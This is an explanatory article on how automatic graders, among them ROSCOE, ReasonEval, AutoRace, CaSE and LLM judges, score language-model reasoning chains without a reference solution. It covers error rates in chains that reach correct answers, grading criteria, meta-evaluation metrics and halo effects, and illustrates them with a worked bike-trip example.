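# How language models grade reasoning chains without a reference solution

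## Why grade the working when the answer can be checked?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually writes out its working before it answers a hard question. In their survey of the field, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide this exchange into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query is the question and any documents supplied with it. The trace, or reasoning chain, is the series of written steps between the question and the final answer. A step is a unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a paragraph, that gets its own score, and a grader is whatever gives the score.

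Most evaluations of language models score only the final answer, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Ring-Zero*. The tester compares each answer with an answer key and reports the share that match. This method is easy to apply, and its results are hard to dispute as long as the key is right. But a reasoning chain can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer, so researchers have built automatic graders that score the reasoning itself.

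### A right answer from wrong working

A short example comes from Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *New Evaluation, Library, and Analysis of Step-by-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced a grader named AutoRace. Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. How far did he ride between the two stops? Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, produced this chain:

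1. Henry travelled 20 + 15 = 35 miles between his first and second stops.
2. Henry travelled 60 − 35 = 25 miles without stopping.
3. The answer is 25.

The answer of 25 miles is right, since the first stop is at mile 20 and the second is at mile 45, but step 1 is wrong. Its sum is correct, but it gives 35 miles as the distance between the stops, when 35 is the combined distance from the start to the first stop and from the second stop to the finish. Step 2 subtracts 35 from the length of the whole trip, which is the correct use of that combined distance, so the error in step 1 doesn't affect the answer. The chain therefore contradicts itself, with the stops 35 miles apart in step 1 and 25 miles apart in step 3. A check of the final answer alone would miss this.

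Hao and colleagues call this a false-positive chain, meaning one that reaches the right final answer through at least one wrong step. It is a "positive" because the answer passes the check, and a false one because the working is wrong. They describe two other types. In one, the argument is plainly bad and the answer is right by luck, as when a model concludes that *A Tale of Two Cities* is not a parody of the Bible because the Bible is much older. In the other, the chain merely restates its answer as a fact.

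Henry's step 2 is harder to grade, because its arithmetic is correct but uses a figure that step 1 mislabelled. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call a step correct when it follows from a false number. For this reason, *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of maths solutions with expert labels, marks only the first wrong step in each solution.

### How common such chains are

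Hao and colleagues checked by hand 100 chains in which Llama-2-70B had reached the right answer on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several everyday facts. They found reasoning errors in 39% of them. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. It is less likely to work in mathematics, but solutions with correct final answers still contain errors there, more often on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of such solutions on grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, whose problems are of olympiad level.

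Those findings are about older models. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the ProcessBench solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024. The newest comparable figure is lower. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 154 chains with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. Most of these errors did not undermine the argument. In eight chains, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before the end. In seven, it was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip in algebra or arithmetic that did not affect the quantity in question. Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of them, the model had to work out, among other things, whether a resonance frequency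 of a violin rises or falls when the player fits a mute to the bridge. It argued from the amplitude, which is the wrong quantity, but its answer was correct because the added mass lowers the frequency as well.

It is hard to say how much of the fall from 51.8% to 16% is due to better models, because the subjects and the marking rules differ. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, while Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false just because its support is incomplete. The 2026 figure also rests on few cases, and the people who set the labels could see the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to overlook. Small models still do badly. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that, for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 50% and 69% of correct answers came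 with reasoning that scored below the paper's cut-off for soundness.

In *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning from supplied documents, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to those documents still reached the right answer. Checking only the answer would have missed these chains.

A fair objection is that a wrong step may not matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps a model's final answer depends on, and finds that it doesn't depend on most of the wrong ones. Of these unused wrong steps, 40% belonged to a strategy the model later abandoned, and the model explicitly corrected another third. For someone who only wants Henry's mileage, the false-positive chain is as useful as a sound one.

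Checking only the final answer works less well when the reasoning chain itself has a use. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, give the example of school mathematics, where pupils read the working to learn from it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that final-answer scores give developers little help in finding what went wrong inside a solution. The working also matters in training. Developers now improve models by rewarding answers that match a key, so a flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, found a correct answer with a flawed derivation in 16.98% of the responses that experts labelled. That is a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers, so it is not comparable with the percentages above.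 They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with a reward that required both a correct answer and a derivation approved by an automatic verifier. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised scores on three sets of competition problems by 8.29, 9.12 and 7.31 percentage points. Those scores are based on final answers, so checking the derivation during training improved answer accuracy too.

The answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of them.

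### Where one step ends and the next begins

Llama's chain about Henry has numbered steps, but most chains are continuous text that someone has to divide before a grader can score each piece. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways to do this: split the text at tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or sentences, split it at paragraphs, have the model insert special markers as it writes, or ask a model to divide the text afterwards. It also notes that the literature has no agreed definition of a step.

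The usual way to divide a solution into steps is to cut at every blank line. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that a blank line can fall in the middle of code or an algebraic derivation, and that some models hardly use blank lines at all. They cut at a blank line only if a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before it. They considered having a strong LLM divide the text, but noted that the cuts vary between runs and that the LLM may alter the text. Zheng and colleagues did use an LLM, because the blank lines in their solutions produced fragments in some places and long, mixed paragraphs in others. The LLM changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

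If Henry's three steps formed one paragraph, a step-by-step grader could show only that the paragraph contained an error. If the first step ended after "20 + 15 = 35", it would be true and the error would be in the second step. Two graders can therefore disagree about a chain only because their authors divided it into steps differently.

### Grading without a model solution

Graders traditionally mark working by comparing it with a model solution. For Henry's trip, the model solution might subtract twice: 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 = 25. A pupil who instead adds the two end stretches, 20 + 15 = 35, and subtracts the total from 60 is also correct, but their working shares almost no intermediate figures with the model solution. Llama's faulty chain has the same numbers in the same order as this second method and differs from it in a few words. If the second method were the model solution, a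 text comparison could easily rate the faulty chain above the correct solution that goes through 45.

Xia and colleagues point out that no single written solution is a reliable standard when many paths lead to the same answer. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) adds that people need a good deal of labour to write these reference chains. Both problems have led to interest in reference-free grading. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a score as reference-free when it uses only the chain and the source text, meaning the problem statement and its question, and as reference-based when it compares the chain with a reference chain. A reference-free grader may still have access to the correct final answer, and its developers may have used worked solutions while building it, as AutoRace's did.

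ROSCOE (2022), ReasonEval (2024), AutoRace (2024) and CaSE (2025) represent the main approaches to grading without a reference solution. They differ in what produces the score.

| Kind of grader | How it scores a chain | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding formula | Turns pieces of text into lists of numbers (embeddings) and computes how similar they are | An embedding model and a fixed formula | ROSCOE |
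| Trained classifier | Computes the probability of each possible label for a step | Many steps with labels to learn from | ReasonEval |
| Prompted LLM, or LLM judge | Generates a verdict in response to written instructions | A capable general model and a prompt | AutoRace, CaSE |

The boundaries between these methods are a little blurred. Some of ROSCOE's scores come from small ready-made language models and don't use embeddings. ReasonEval starts from an LLM but replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs label probabilities, so it takes no instructions and writes no explanation. It closely resembles a process reward model, which is trained to score each step, usually to guide training or search. Only AutoRace and CaSE prompt a general-purpose LLM and use its reply as the grade.

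### How to score a grader

Graders need testing too, and researchers call this meta-evaluation. They run the grader on chains that people have labelled, or on good chains with errors planted in them, and compare its output with the labels or the planted errors. Hao and colleagues, for example, tested AutoRace on 300 chains from a logical-deduction task, of which human readers had marked 294 wrong and 6 correct. The AutoRace counts in the table below are calculated from its published success rates, which are rounded. The counts in brackets are for an imaginary grader that marks every chain wrong without reading it.

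| | Grader marks it wrong | Grader marks it correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong chain (294)** | Caught error: about 285 (294) | Missed error: about 9 (0) |
| **Correct chain (6)** | False alarm: 0 (6) | Correct pass: 6 (0) |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. AutoRace gets 291 of 300 right, or 97%. The imaginary grader gets 294, or 98%, without evaluating any of the chains. When nearly all the chains are wrong, accuracy depends mostly on how readily a grader marks them wrong.

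One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on wrong and correct chains. This gives AutoRace about 98% and the imaginary grader 50%. Another is macro-F1. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chains given the label that should have received it) and recall (the share of chains that should have received the label that did), so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "wrong" and the F1 for "correct", about 0.78 for AutoRace and 0.49 for the imaginary grader. AutoRace scores lower on this measure because it labeled about 15 chains "correct" when only 6 were. With so few correct chains in the test, one different verdict would change the result noticeably, whichever formula is used. Zheng and colleagues use "F1" to mean the harmonic mean of the success rates on wrong and correct solutions.

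A judge can get high recall on wrong chains by flagging almost every chain, so recall alone doesn't show that it can tell wrong chains from sound ones. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight LLM judges, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest recall, catching 97.2% of the wrong chains. But it flagged 94.5% of all chains and passed only 7.8% of the sound ones.

These measures require a verdict, but many graders give a number, so the result depends on the cutoff between pass and fail. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids the choice of cutoff. It is the probability that the grader gives a randomly chosen wrong chain a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A judge that returns only a verdict has no scores to rank, so Xia and colleagues give an AUC for ReasonEval but not for GPT-4. Golovneva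 and colleagues report Somers' D, a rank correlation from −1 to 1 that equals twice the AUC minus one when the label is either "error" or "no error".

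## What do validity, redundancy, relevance and coherence mean, and can a grader tell them apart?

A single score for a reasoning chain doesn't show what is wrong with it, so many methods score several qualities separately. However, papers sometimes define the same word differently. "Coherence" is the worst case, with a different meaning in each of Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, CaSE and ROSCOE.

### Four criteria

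Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four groups, which one version of their survey calls groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. The published version replaces groundedness with a wider term, factuality. All four apply to individual steps, and a step can fail several at once.

**Groundedness** means that a step agrees with the query. If a document in the query gives Einstein's year of birth as 1879 and a step gives 1789, the step is ungrounded. In mathematics, a grounded step uses the right numbers and conditions from the question. Factuality also covers facts that the model has to know because the query doesn't supply them. Trivia is easy to look up, but common sense is much harder to verify.

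**Validity** means that a step contains no logical error. For factual and common-sense questions, researchers usually define it as entailment, meaning that the earlier steps imply the new one or at least don't contradict it. For mathematics and logic, they more often define it as the correctness of the calculation or inference.

**Coherence** means that earlier steps have supplied whatever a new step relies on. The survey's example of an incoherent step is "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a chain that has never explained where 42 comes from. Shuffling the steps of a good chain is an easy way to make it incoherent. Each step can still follow from the question, so it remains valid, but some steps now appear before the ones they depend on.

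**Utility** means that a step helps to reach the correct final answer. A narrow measure is whether the step belongs to a correct solution. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 complete the solution. A more general measure is how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from the step many times. This needs only an answer key, so it is easy to do on a large scale, but it can reward wrong steps. Llama's false claim that Henry's two stops were 35 miles apart led directly to the right answer, so it would probably get a high utility score.

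### The same words in different methods

Xia and colleagues, who built ReasonEval, score reasoning steps for validity and redundancy. They call a step redundant if it is correct but doesn't help solve the problem, so a wrong step that doesn't help either counts only as invalid.

*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaSE, with criteria borrowed from the way teachers assess mathematics. In CaSE, a step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution, so relevance combines groundedness with utility. A step is coherent if it follows logically from the preceding ones, which is close to what others call validity, in the sense of entailment.

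A chain fails ROSCOE's coherency criterion if its steps contradict each other or do not follow a cohesive story. In AutoRace, an LLM writes the criteria after studying wrong chains, so they are not fixed.

| Method | Its term | What the term means there | Nearest term in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval | Validity | No mistake in calculation or logic | Validity, as correctness |
| ReasonEval | Redundancy | Correct, but no help in solving the problem | Lack of utility |
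| CaSE | Relevance | Grounded in the question and addresses a needed part of the solution | Groundedness and utility together |
| CaSE | Coherence | Follows logically from the preceding steps | Validity, as entailment, with some coherence |
| ROSCOE | Coherency | No contradictions, and a cohesive story | Validity in its weaker form, with some coherence |
| AutoRace | Varies | Whatever the LLM writes for the task | Varies |

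Henry's 60-mile trip, with stops after 20 miles and 15 miles before the end, shows where these definitions part company. Suppose a model gives this invented solution:

1. The first stop is at mile 20.
2. The distance between the stops is 45 − 20 = 25 miles.
3. That is less than half of the whole trip.
4. Henry ate lunch at the second stop.

The model then answers 25, which is correct. These are reasonable labels for the four steps:

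| Step | Survey's criteria | ReasonEval | CaSE | ROSCOE's coherency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First stop at mile 20 | Passes, though its utility is arguable | Valid, perhaps redundant | Relevant and coherent | Passes |
| 2. 45 − 20 = 25 | Valid and useful, but incoherent | Valid, not redundant | Relevant; coherence arguable | No contradiction |
| 3. Less than half the trip | Valid and coherent, but no utility | Valid, redundant | Coherent, but irrelevant | No contradiction |
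| 4. Lunch | Ungrounded, no utility | Probably invalid | Irrelevant and incoherent | No contradiction, but strays from the story |

Step 2 is true and its arithmetic is right, but the chain never explains that the second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45. Under the survey's definitions, this makes the step valid but incoherent. ReasonEval has no label for a skipped premise, so a grader using it would naturally pass the step. A judge using CaSE could pass or fail it, because the number 45 doesn't follow from step 1, but the judge also sees the question and can work out the number from there.

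CaSE labels both steps 3 and 4 "irrelevant", but for different reasons. Step 3 is true but useless, and the model made up step 4. A developer would want to know which happened, because a model that invents facts needs a different remedy from one that rambles. The survey's criteria distinguish the two problems. ReasonEval does so only if it counts the invented lunch as an error. If it counts the lunch as a harmless aside, it labels both steps redundant.

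### How much can a chain leave out?

Whether the gap in step 2 is a fault depends on the reader. Most adults will fill in 60 − 15 = 45 without noticing, while a child who is learning to solve such problems may need to see it. Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other criteria. Their example is the statement "A part of something is present in that something" from WorldTree V2, a collection of explanations for science questions. Dalvi and colleagues (2021) annotated this step as necessary, while Ott and colleagues (2023) annotated it as unnecessary. Both decisions are defensible, because the statement tells a human reader nothing new, but a strict derivation has a gap without it.

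Language models often skip trivial inferences, and according to the survey, human annotators disagree significantly about which steps a writer may take for granted. Lee and Hockenmaier say this disagreement is why few graders and datasets address coherence.

Redundancy raises the opposite question of how much a chain may include. Step 1 of the example only repeats part of the problem. Xia and colleagues found that models from the Abel family got higher redundancy scores than others because they often restate the problem before solving it, which ReasonEval treats as no progress. However, some teachers tell pupils to restate the problem first. It is also unclear whether checking is redundant. Repeating a calculation and getting the same result adds nothing to the solution, but it could have exposed a mistake. Xia and colleagues report that redundant steps are harder to identify than wrong ones,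 which they attribute to the ambiguity of redundancy.

The standards for coherence and redundancy also conflict. Strict grading for coherence would penalize leaving out the sentence about parts and wholes, but strict grading for redundancy would penalize including it. Anyone who scores both has to decide first who the reader is, and tell both the annotators and the grader. Otherwise, a grader's apparent errors on these criteria may only be differences of taste.

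Validity is less exposed to this problem, because people rarely argue about whether 45 − 20 is 25.

### Do graders that catch one fault catch the others?

Separate scores are useful only if they carry different information. Lee and Hockenmaier looked at this by comparing how grader models perform on different criteria. On REVEAL, which contains human-labelled chains that answer factual questions, performance on validity correlated only weakly with performance on groundedness. This is plausible, since checking a claim against a document is a different task from checking an inference. On PRMBench, which contains mathematical solutions with planted errors, performance on validity and coherence correlated highly. For validity and utility, they report an R² of 0.69 (a correlation of about 0.83), which means performance on one accounts for 69% of the variation in performance on the other.

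These correlations compare graders, not chains. They show that graders that are good at finding invalid steps also tend to be good at finding incoherent ones, which could be true even if they never confused the two.

The PRMBench result also depends on the kind of grader. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to introduce particular types of error. Their "step consistency" errors are contradictions between steps, and their "prerequisite sensitivity" errors are missing conditions or premises. The survey uses these two types to represent validity and coherence. The correlation between scores on the two types, calculated from the published results, is 0.92 across the 14 open process reward models in the test, but only 0.55 across the seven open LLMs prompted as judges. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-72B,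 was much better at detecting contradictions (71.6 out of 100) than missing premises (47.4).

Redundancy is easier to tell apart, as its scores have a correlation of only about 0.53 with those for step consistency across the same 14 reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the group's best score on contradictions (71.1) but scored only 50.4 on redundancy, where the 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval led with 61.0. This may be because ReasonEval was trained on labels that include a "neutral" class for correct steps that make no progress. It may also have had an advantage because PRMBench takes its solutions from PRM800K, the dataset that supplied those labels.

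Criteria can be worth scoring separately even when they correlate strongly. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey describes work in which a classifier trained to accept only steps that were both valid and useful did substantially better than classifiers trained on either quality alone. In other work, averaging an LLM judge's validity and utility scores was better for choosing among candidate solutions than using one score alone. Combining validity and utility would gain little if they were the same. The survey attributes the difference between them mainly to steps that are logically wrong but still reach the correct answer.

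Some graders also tie their scores together by design. ReasonEval estimates three probabilities for each step. Its validity score is the sum of two of them, and its redundancy score is one of those two, so a step can never score higher on redundancy than on validity. This matches the definition, since only a valid step can be redundant, but it means that a correlation between the two scores comes partly from how they are calculated.

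### One judge, four scores

A more direct test is to compare the scores a single judge gives for different qualities. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected such scores in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, mainly to rank models by the quality of their reasoning. They sampled 16 chains per question from nine open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. They estimated a model's confidence in each chain from the probabilities it had assigned to its own tokens, averaged over the least probable tenth. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then graded a sample of the most confident 10% of chains for each model and question set.

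The judge gives each chain four marks from 1 to 5, for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Faithfulness here means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, so it is closer to what the survey calls validity than to faithfulness to a source. A chain's reasoning score is the average of (*s* − 1)/4 over its four marks *s*, and ranges from 0 to 1. Pathak and colleagues average these scores over the confident chains to get the Filtered Reasoning Score, which they report on a scale of 0 to 100.

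The filter changes the rankings substantially. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both answered 63.6% of the MATH500 questions correctly, but their filtered scores were 94.0 and 77.5. Qwen2.5-7B ranked first on average accuracy and seventh on the filtered score. The score therefore measures something that accuracy misses, but it is less clear that the judge measures four separate things.

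For ranking these models, the judge in effect produced two scores, one for faithfulness, coherence and utility and another for factuality. The first three had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Factuality's correlations with them were lower, at 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four marks (a correlation of 0.994), while factuality alone gave a somewhat different one (0.861).

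One explanation for the correlations is that the qualities really do go together. Pathak and colleagues give an example in which a small model has to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It lists the factors wrongly and gets 4, then finds 12 by another method, writes that it is confused, and repeats the calculation several times before giving the correct answer, 23. The judge gave this chain 2 out of 5 on every quality. That seems fair, because the wrong list led to a contradiction, which led to the repetition. The choice of models would also strengthen the correlations. They come from 54 combinations of model and question set, and the models ranged from very weak to fairly strong. A weak model tends to be bad at everything, so its marks will all be low even if the judge considers each quality carefully.

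The other explanation is that all four marks reflect a single overall judgement of the chain, which psychologists call the halo effect in human raters. This could easily happen here because the judge gives all four marks in one reply to one prompt. The prompt also includes the correct final answer, which could affect how the judge grades the whole chain.

A chain about howling wolves, from the model Phi-4-Reasoning, fits this explanation better. The model solves an easy problem correctly and then repeats itself at length. The judge gave the chain 5 for factuality and 2 for each of the other qualities, so its reasoning score was 0.44. The low mark for utility is right, because the marking instructions list repetition as a fault there. They don't list it under faithfulness or coherence, which got the same low mark. This is only one chain, and long repetition may well spoil its flow, but a judge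 that kept the criteria apart should at least have given it a better mark for consistency. The repetition doesn't seem to have lowered the mark for factuality.

*FACT-E*, by Sun, Zuo and colleagues, describes a related weakness in models that evaluate their own reasoning. Such a model may confidently accept a chain as coherent even though one step does not validly lead to the next. It can evidently give a text credit for its logic because the text reads smoothly.

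Overlapping definitions probably account for part of the correlation too. Pathak and colleagues told the judge to lower the faithfulness score for unjustified leaps and the coherence score for missing connecting logic. The missing 45 in Henry's chain counts as both. Utility requires correct calculations, so a wrong sum lowers it even if the step was sensible to attempt. Even a judge who followed these instructions perfectly would give correlated scores.

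Research on essay marking gives some idea of how large the halo effect might be. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark school essays on several qualities, then measured how strongly each judge's marks still correlated after allowing for the essays' overall quality. When six of the cheaper judges marked each quality in a separate call, the median remaining correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so the drop must come from the way of asking. Sunkavalli also warns that a raw correlation between marks doesn't prove a halo effect, since good writers tend to be good at several things, and found no credible evidence that the LLMs were more prone to it than trained human markers.

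The essay experiment makes it likely that some of the 0.90 to 0.98 correlation above comes from asking for all the marks at once. Essays are not reasoning chains, though, and the figures are not comparable, because Pathak and colleagues did not adjust theirs for overall quality. Others already take precautions against one mark influencing another. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately in its main tests, citing research on halo effects in people and LLMs.

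People can separate at least some of these qualities. The experts who labelled data for Do and colleagues found many solutions relevant and coherent throughout even though they contained a wrong step, so it is hard to believe that the qualities always vary together. The finer distinctions in the judge's marks are still doubtful, because its instructions overlap and it gave all the marks in response to a single prompt. Until someone repeats the experiment with separate calls and sharper definitions, it is safer to treat the judge's marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility as one score for general soundness, and factuality as a second score.

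A cleaner test would introduce one fault at a time. For Henry's trip, a tester could start with a complete solution, delete only the line 60 − 15 = 45, and have the judge mark both versions. A judge that applies the survey's criteria correctly should give the shortened version a lower mark for coherence and the same mark for validity.

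## How does ROSCOE score reasoning by comparing texts?

Golovneva and colleagues at Meta AI released ROSCOE in December 2022, before LLM judges were common. It consists of 18 scores, each from 0 (failure) to 1 (perfect). Fixed formulas compute these scores from the output of models small enough to run on a user's own machine.

To build ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues first read explanations from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, and sorted the faults into nine types: bad grammar, details that contradict the question (factuality), invented information (hallucination), redundancy, repetition, missing steps, incoherence, gaps in common sense and wrong arithmetic. They then designed 18 scores, grouped into four families, to detect these faults. Seven of the scores need a reference solution.

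| Family | What it examines | Scores that need no reference | Scores that need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Steps or words, matched with the most similar part of another text | Faithfulness-Step, Faithfulness-Token, Informativeness-Step, Repetition-Token | Hallucination, Redundancy, Missing Step, Commonsense, Reasoning Alignment, Semantic Coverage-Step |
| Semantic similarity | Whole chains, or whole steps compared with each other | Informativeness-Chain, Repetition-Step | Semantic Coverage-Chain |
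| Logical inference | Contradictions between pairs of sentences | Self-Consistency, Source-Consistency | None |
| Language coherence | Fluency and grammar | Perplexity-Chain, Perplexity-Step, Grammar | None |

### The alignment score

Most of ROSCOE is based on one calculation, which measures how similar two sentences are. The embedding of a sentence works like an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the similarity of their sentences. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

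To score a step, ROSCOE computes its cosine with every sentence of the source (the problem statement and question), keeps the highest and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

r-align = (1 + highest cosine) / 2

Faithfulness-Step is the average of r-align over all the steps. The calculation below applies ROSCOE's formula to Llama's faulty chain about Henry's bike trip, using invented cosines.

| Step | "Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip" | "He stops after 20 miles…" | "How far did he ride…?" | r-align |
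|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20 + 15 = 35 miles between the stops | 0.55 | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.90 |
| 2. 60 − 35 = 25 miles without stopping | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 3. The answer is 25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.30** | 0.65 |

The chain's faithfulness is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.80. The wrong step, step 1, gets the highest score because it uses the same words as the question. Correcting it would take only a few words. If the change lowered its highest cosine from 0.80 to 0.78, the correct chain would score slightly lower than the faulty one.

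Step 3 scores low because it is short and shares little with the source, although its answer is right. A real chain from GPT-3 also scored low despite being correct. GPT-3 was given a story about someone wrapping a tie for Father's Day and had to judge the claim that the present was for Christmas. It replied that the claim was incorrect "because it was Father's Day", but the faithfulness score was only 0.635, on a scale where even a step unrelated to the source gets about 0.5.

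Faithfulness-Token repeats the calculation with individual tokens as well as steps. Informativeness-Step also compares in the opposite direction, matching each source sentence with the most similar step, so a chain that ignores part of the problem should score lower. A chain can easily score well in both directions by copying the source. When asked about a Russian siege of the fortress of Azov, GPT-3 reproduced most of the passage. Its chain scored 0.966 for informativeness, but the human annotators marked it as redundant.

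### Repetition, contradiction and fluency

Repetition-Step finds the highest cosine similarity between any step and an earlier one, then computes (1 − highest similarity) / 2. An exact repeat scores 0, and a chain whose steps are all unrelated scores about 0.5.

Mathematical steps can look alike without repeating anything. In one GSM8K problem, Mary has two plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more and gives away one from each ledge. A reasoning chain for this problem correctly computes 80, 98, 40 and finally 58, and nearly every sentence mentions potted plants. Its repetition score was 0.001, as low as that of chains with real repetition.

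The logical-inference scores instead use a natural-language-inference (NLI) model, which takes two sentences and estimates how likely the first is to imply the second, contradict it, or do neither. Self-Consistency is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps. Source-Consistency uses the same formula but compares each step with each sentence of the source. If the model gives even one pair a 90% probability of contradiction, the whole chain scores at most 0.1 on that measure.

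This comes closer to checking logic than a cosine does, but the NLI model compares only two sentences at a time. It would probably miss the contradiction between steps 1 and 3 of Henry's chain, because "The answer is 25" conflicts with step 1 only for a reader who also knows the question. Many false inferences are compatible with each earlier sentence alone and turn out to be wrong only when the reader combines those sentences. The NLI model can also miss plain contradictions. Given a scene of people standing in line for beer and curry, GPT-3 denied that people were standing in line, on the grounds that they were "not just standing in line", yet Source-Consistency was 0.976.

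The language-coherence scores come from a grammar classifier and GPT-2 Large, an older language model. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text, and ROSCOE inverts it so that predictable text scores higher. On human-rated GSM8K chains, however, higher Perplexity-Chain scores tended to go with lower overall quality (a correlation of −0.33). Repetition may be part of the reason, since repeated text is easy to predict.

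### What a missing reference takes away

ROSCOE's Redundancy score finds the step that is least similar to anything in a reference solution, so it can't be computed without one. The two repetition scores don't need a reference, but they are designed to catch only steps that repeat earlier ones. The step "That is less than half of the whole trip" adds nothing to the solution of Henry's problem, but neither score is designed to catch it because it doesn't repeat an earlier step.

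Missing steps are a bigger gap in the reference-free scores. The Missing Step score checks for reference steps that have no counterpart in the chain, and no reference-free score replaces it. When Golovneva and colleagues deleted steps from good chains, the reference-free scores did not consistently detect the deletions across datasets. A missing step was the most common fault that annotators marked in each of the five sets of model-written chains. In the GSM8K set, it affected 81 of 200 chains.

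On GSM8K, which comes with worked solutions, the best correlation (Somers' D) between a ROSCOE score and human ratings of overall quality was 0.32 without a reference solution and 0.81 with one. For missing steps, the figures were 0.35 and 0.90. A reference may help less on harder problems, because their solutions tend to resemble each other less than solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems do.

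### Planted errors and human labels

In the first of two tests of ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues took correct worked solutions from six datasets and altered half of them by rule. They repeated, deleted, shuffled or negated steps, inserted steps from other problems, damaged the grammar, and in math problems changed numbers and operations. ROSCOE's best Somers' D was between 0.88 and 1 on five of the datasets and 0.79 on the sixth, a set of logic puzzles called ProofWriter. Older measures of text quality did much worse. On the MATH problems, they reached at most 0.28, compared with 0.95 for ROSCOE.

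For the second test, five expert annotators marked errors in chains that language models had written. The best values fell to between 0.54 and 0.82 but were still better than those of the older measures.

All these figures are the highest among many combinations of score, embedding model and error type. On MATH, the 0.95 is for detecting a step that appears twice word for word, which a simple text search could also do. The human-labelled results have the same problem:

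| Dataset | Best Somers' D | Score that achieved it | Error it detected | Chains with that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 0.82 | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 25 of 210 |
| ESNLI (whether one text supports another) | 0.80 | Repetition-Token | Hallucination | 4 of 151 |
| COSMOS-QA (common sense) | 0.66 | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 15 of 195 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.64 | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 13 of 200 |
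| SemEval (everyday stories) | 0.54 | Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 19 of 209 |

All the best results come from repetition scores. The ESNLI result is probably a coincidence, because it is based on four chains and there is no obvious reason why a repetition score should detect invented information. The other four results are more believable, because a rambling chain is likely to repeat itself. But they may also reflect chain length. Adding a step can raise the highest similarity between steps but never lower it, so long chains tend to get worse repetition scores even if they repeat nothing.

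Logic errors were much harder to detect. On GSM8K, Self-Consistency had the highest correlation with them, at 0.22, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.61. Faithfulness-Step had correlations close to zero with both logic errors and overall quality.

Part of the drop between the two tests comes from how Golovneva and colleagues prepared their embedding model. They fine-tuned it on training problems from the same datasets, altered by the same rules. The training moved each problem's embedding closer to that of its correct chain and further from that of an altered one. This helped considerably with planted errors. When the error was one random number in a MATH solution, Faithfulness-Step had a correlation of 0.06 or 0.07 using ordinary embedding models and 0.38 using the fine-tuned one. Informativeness-Chain, which embeds the whole chain at once, reached 0.70 after fine-tuning.

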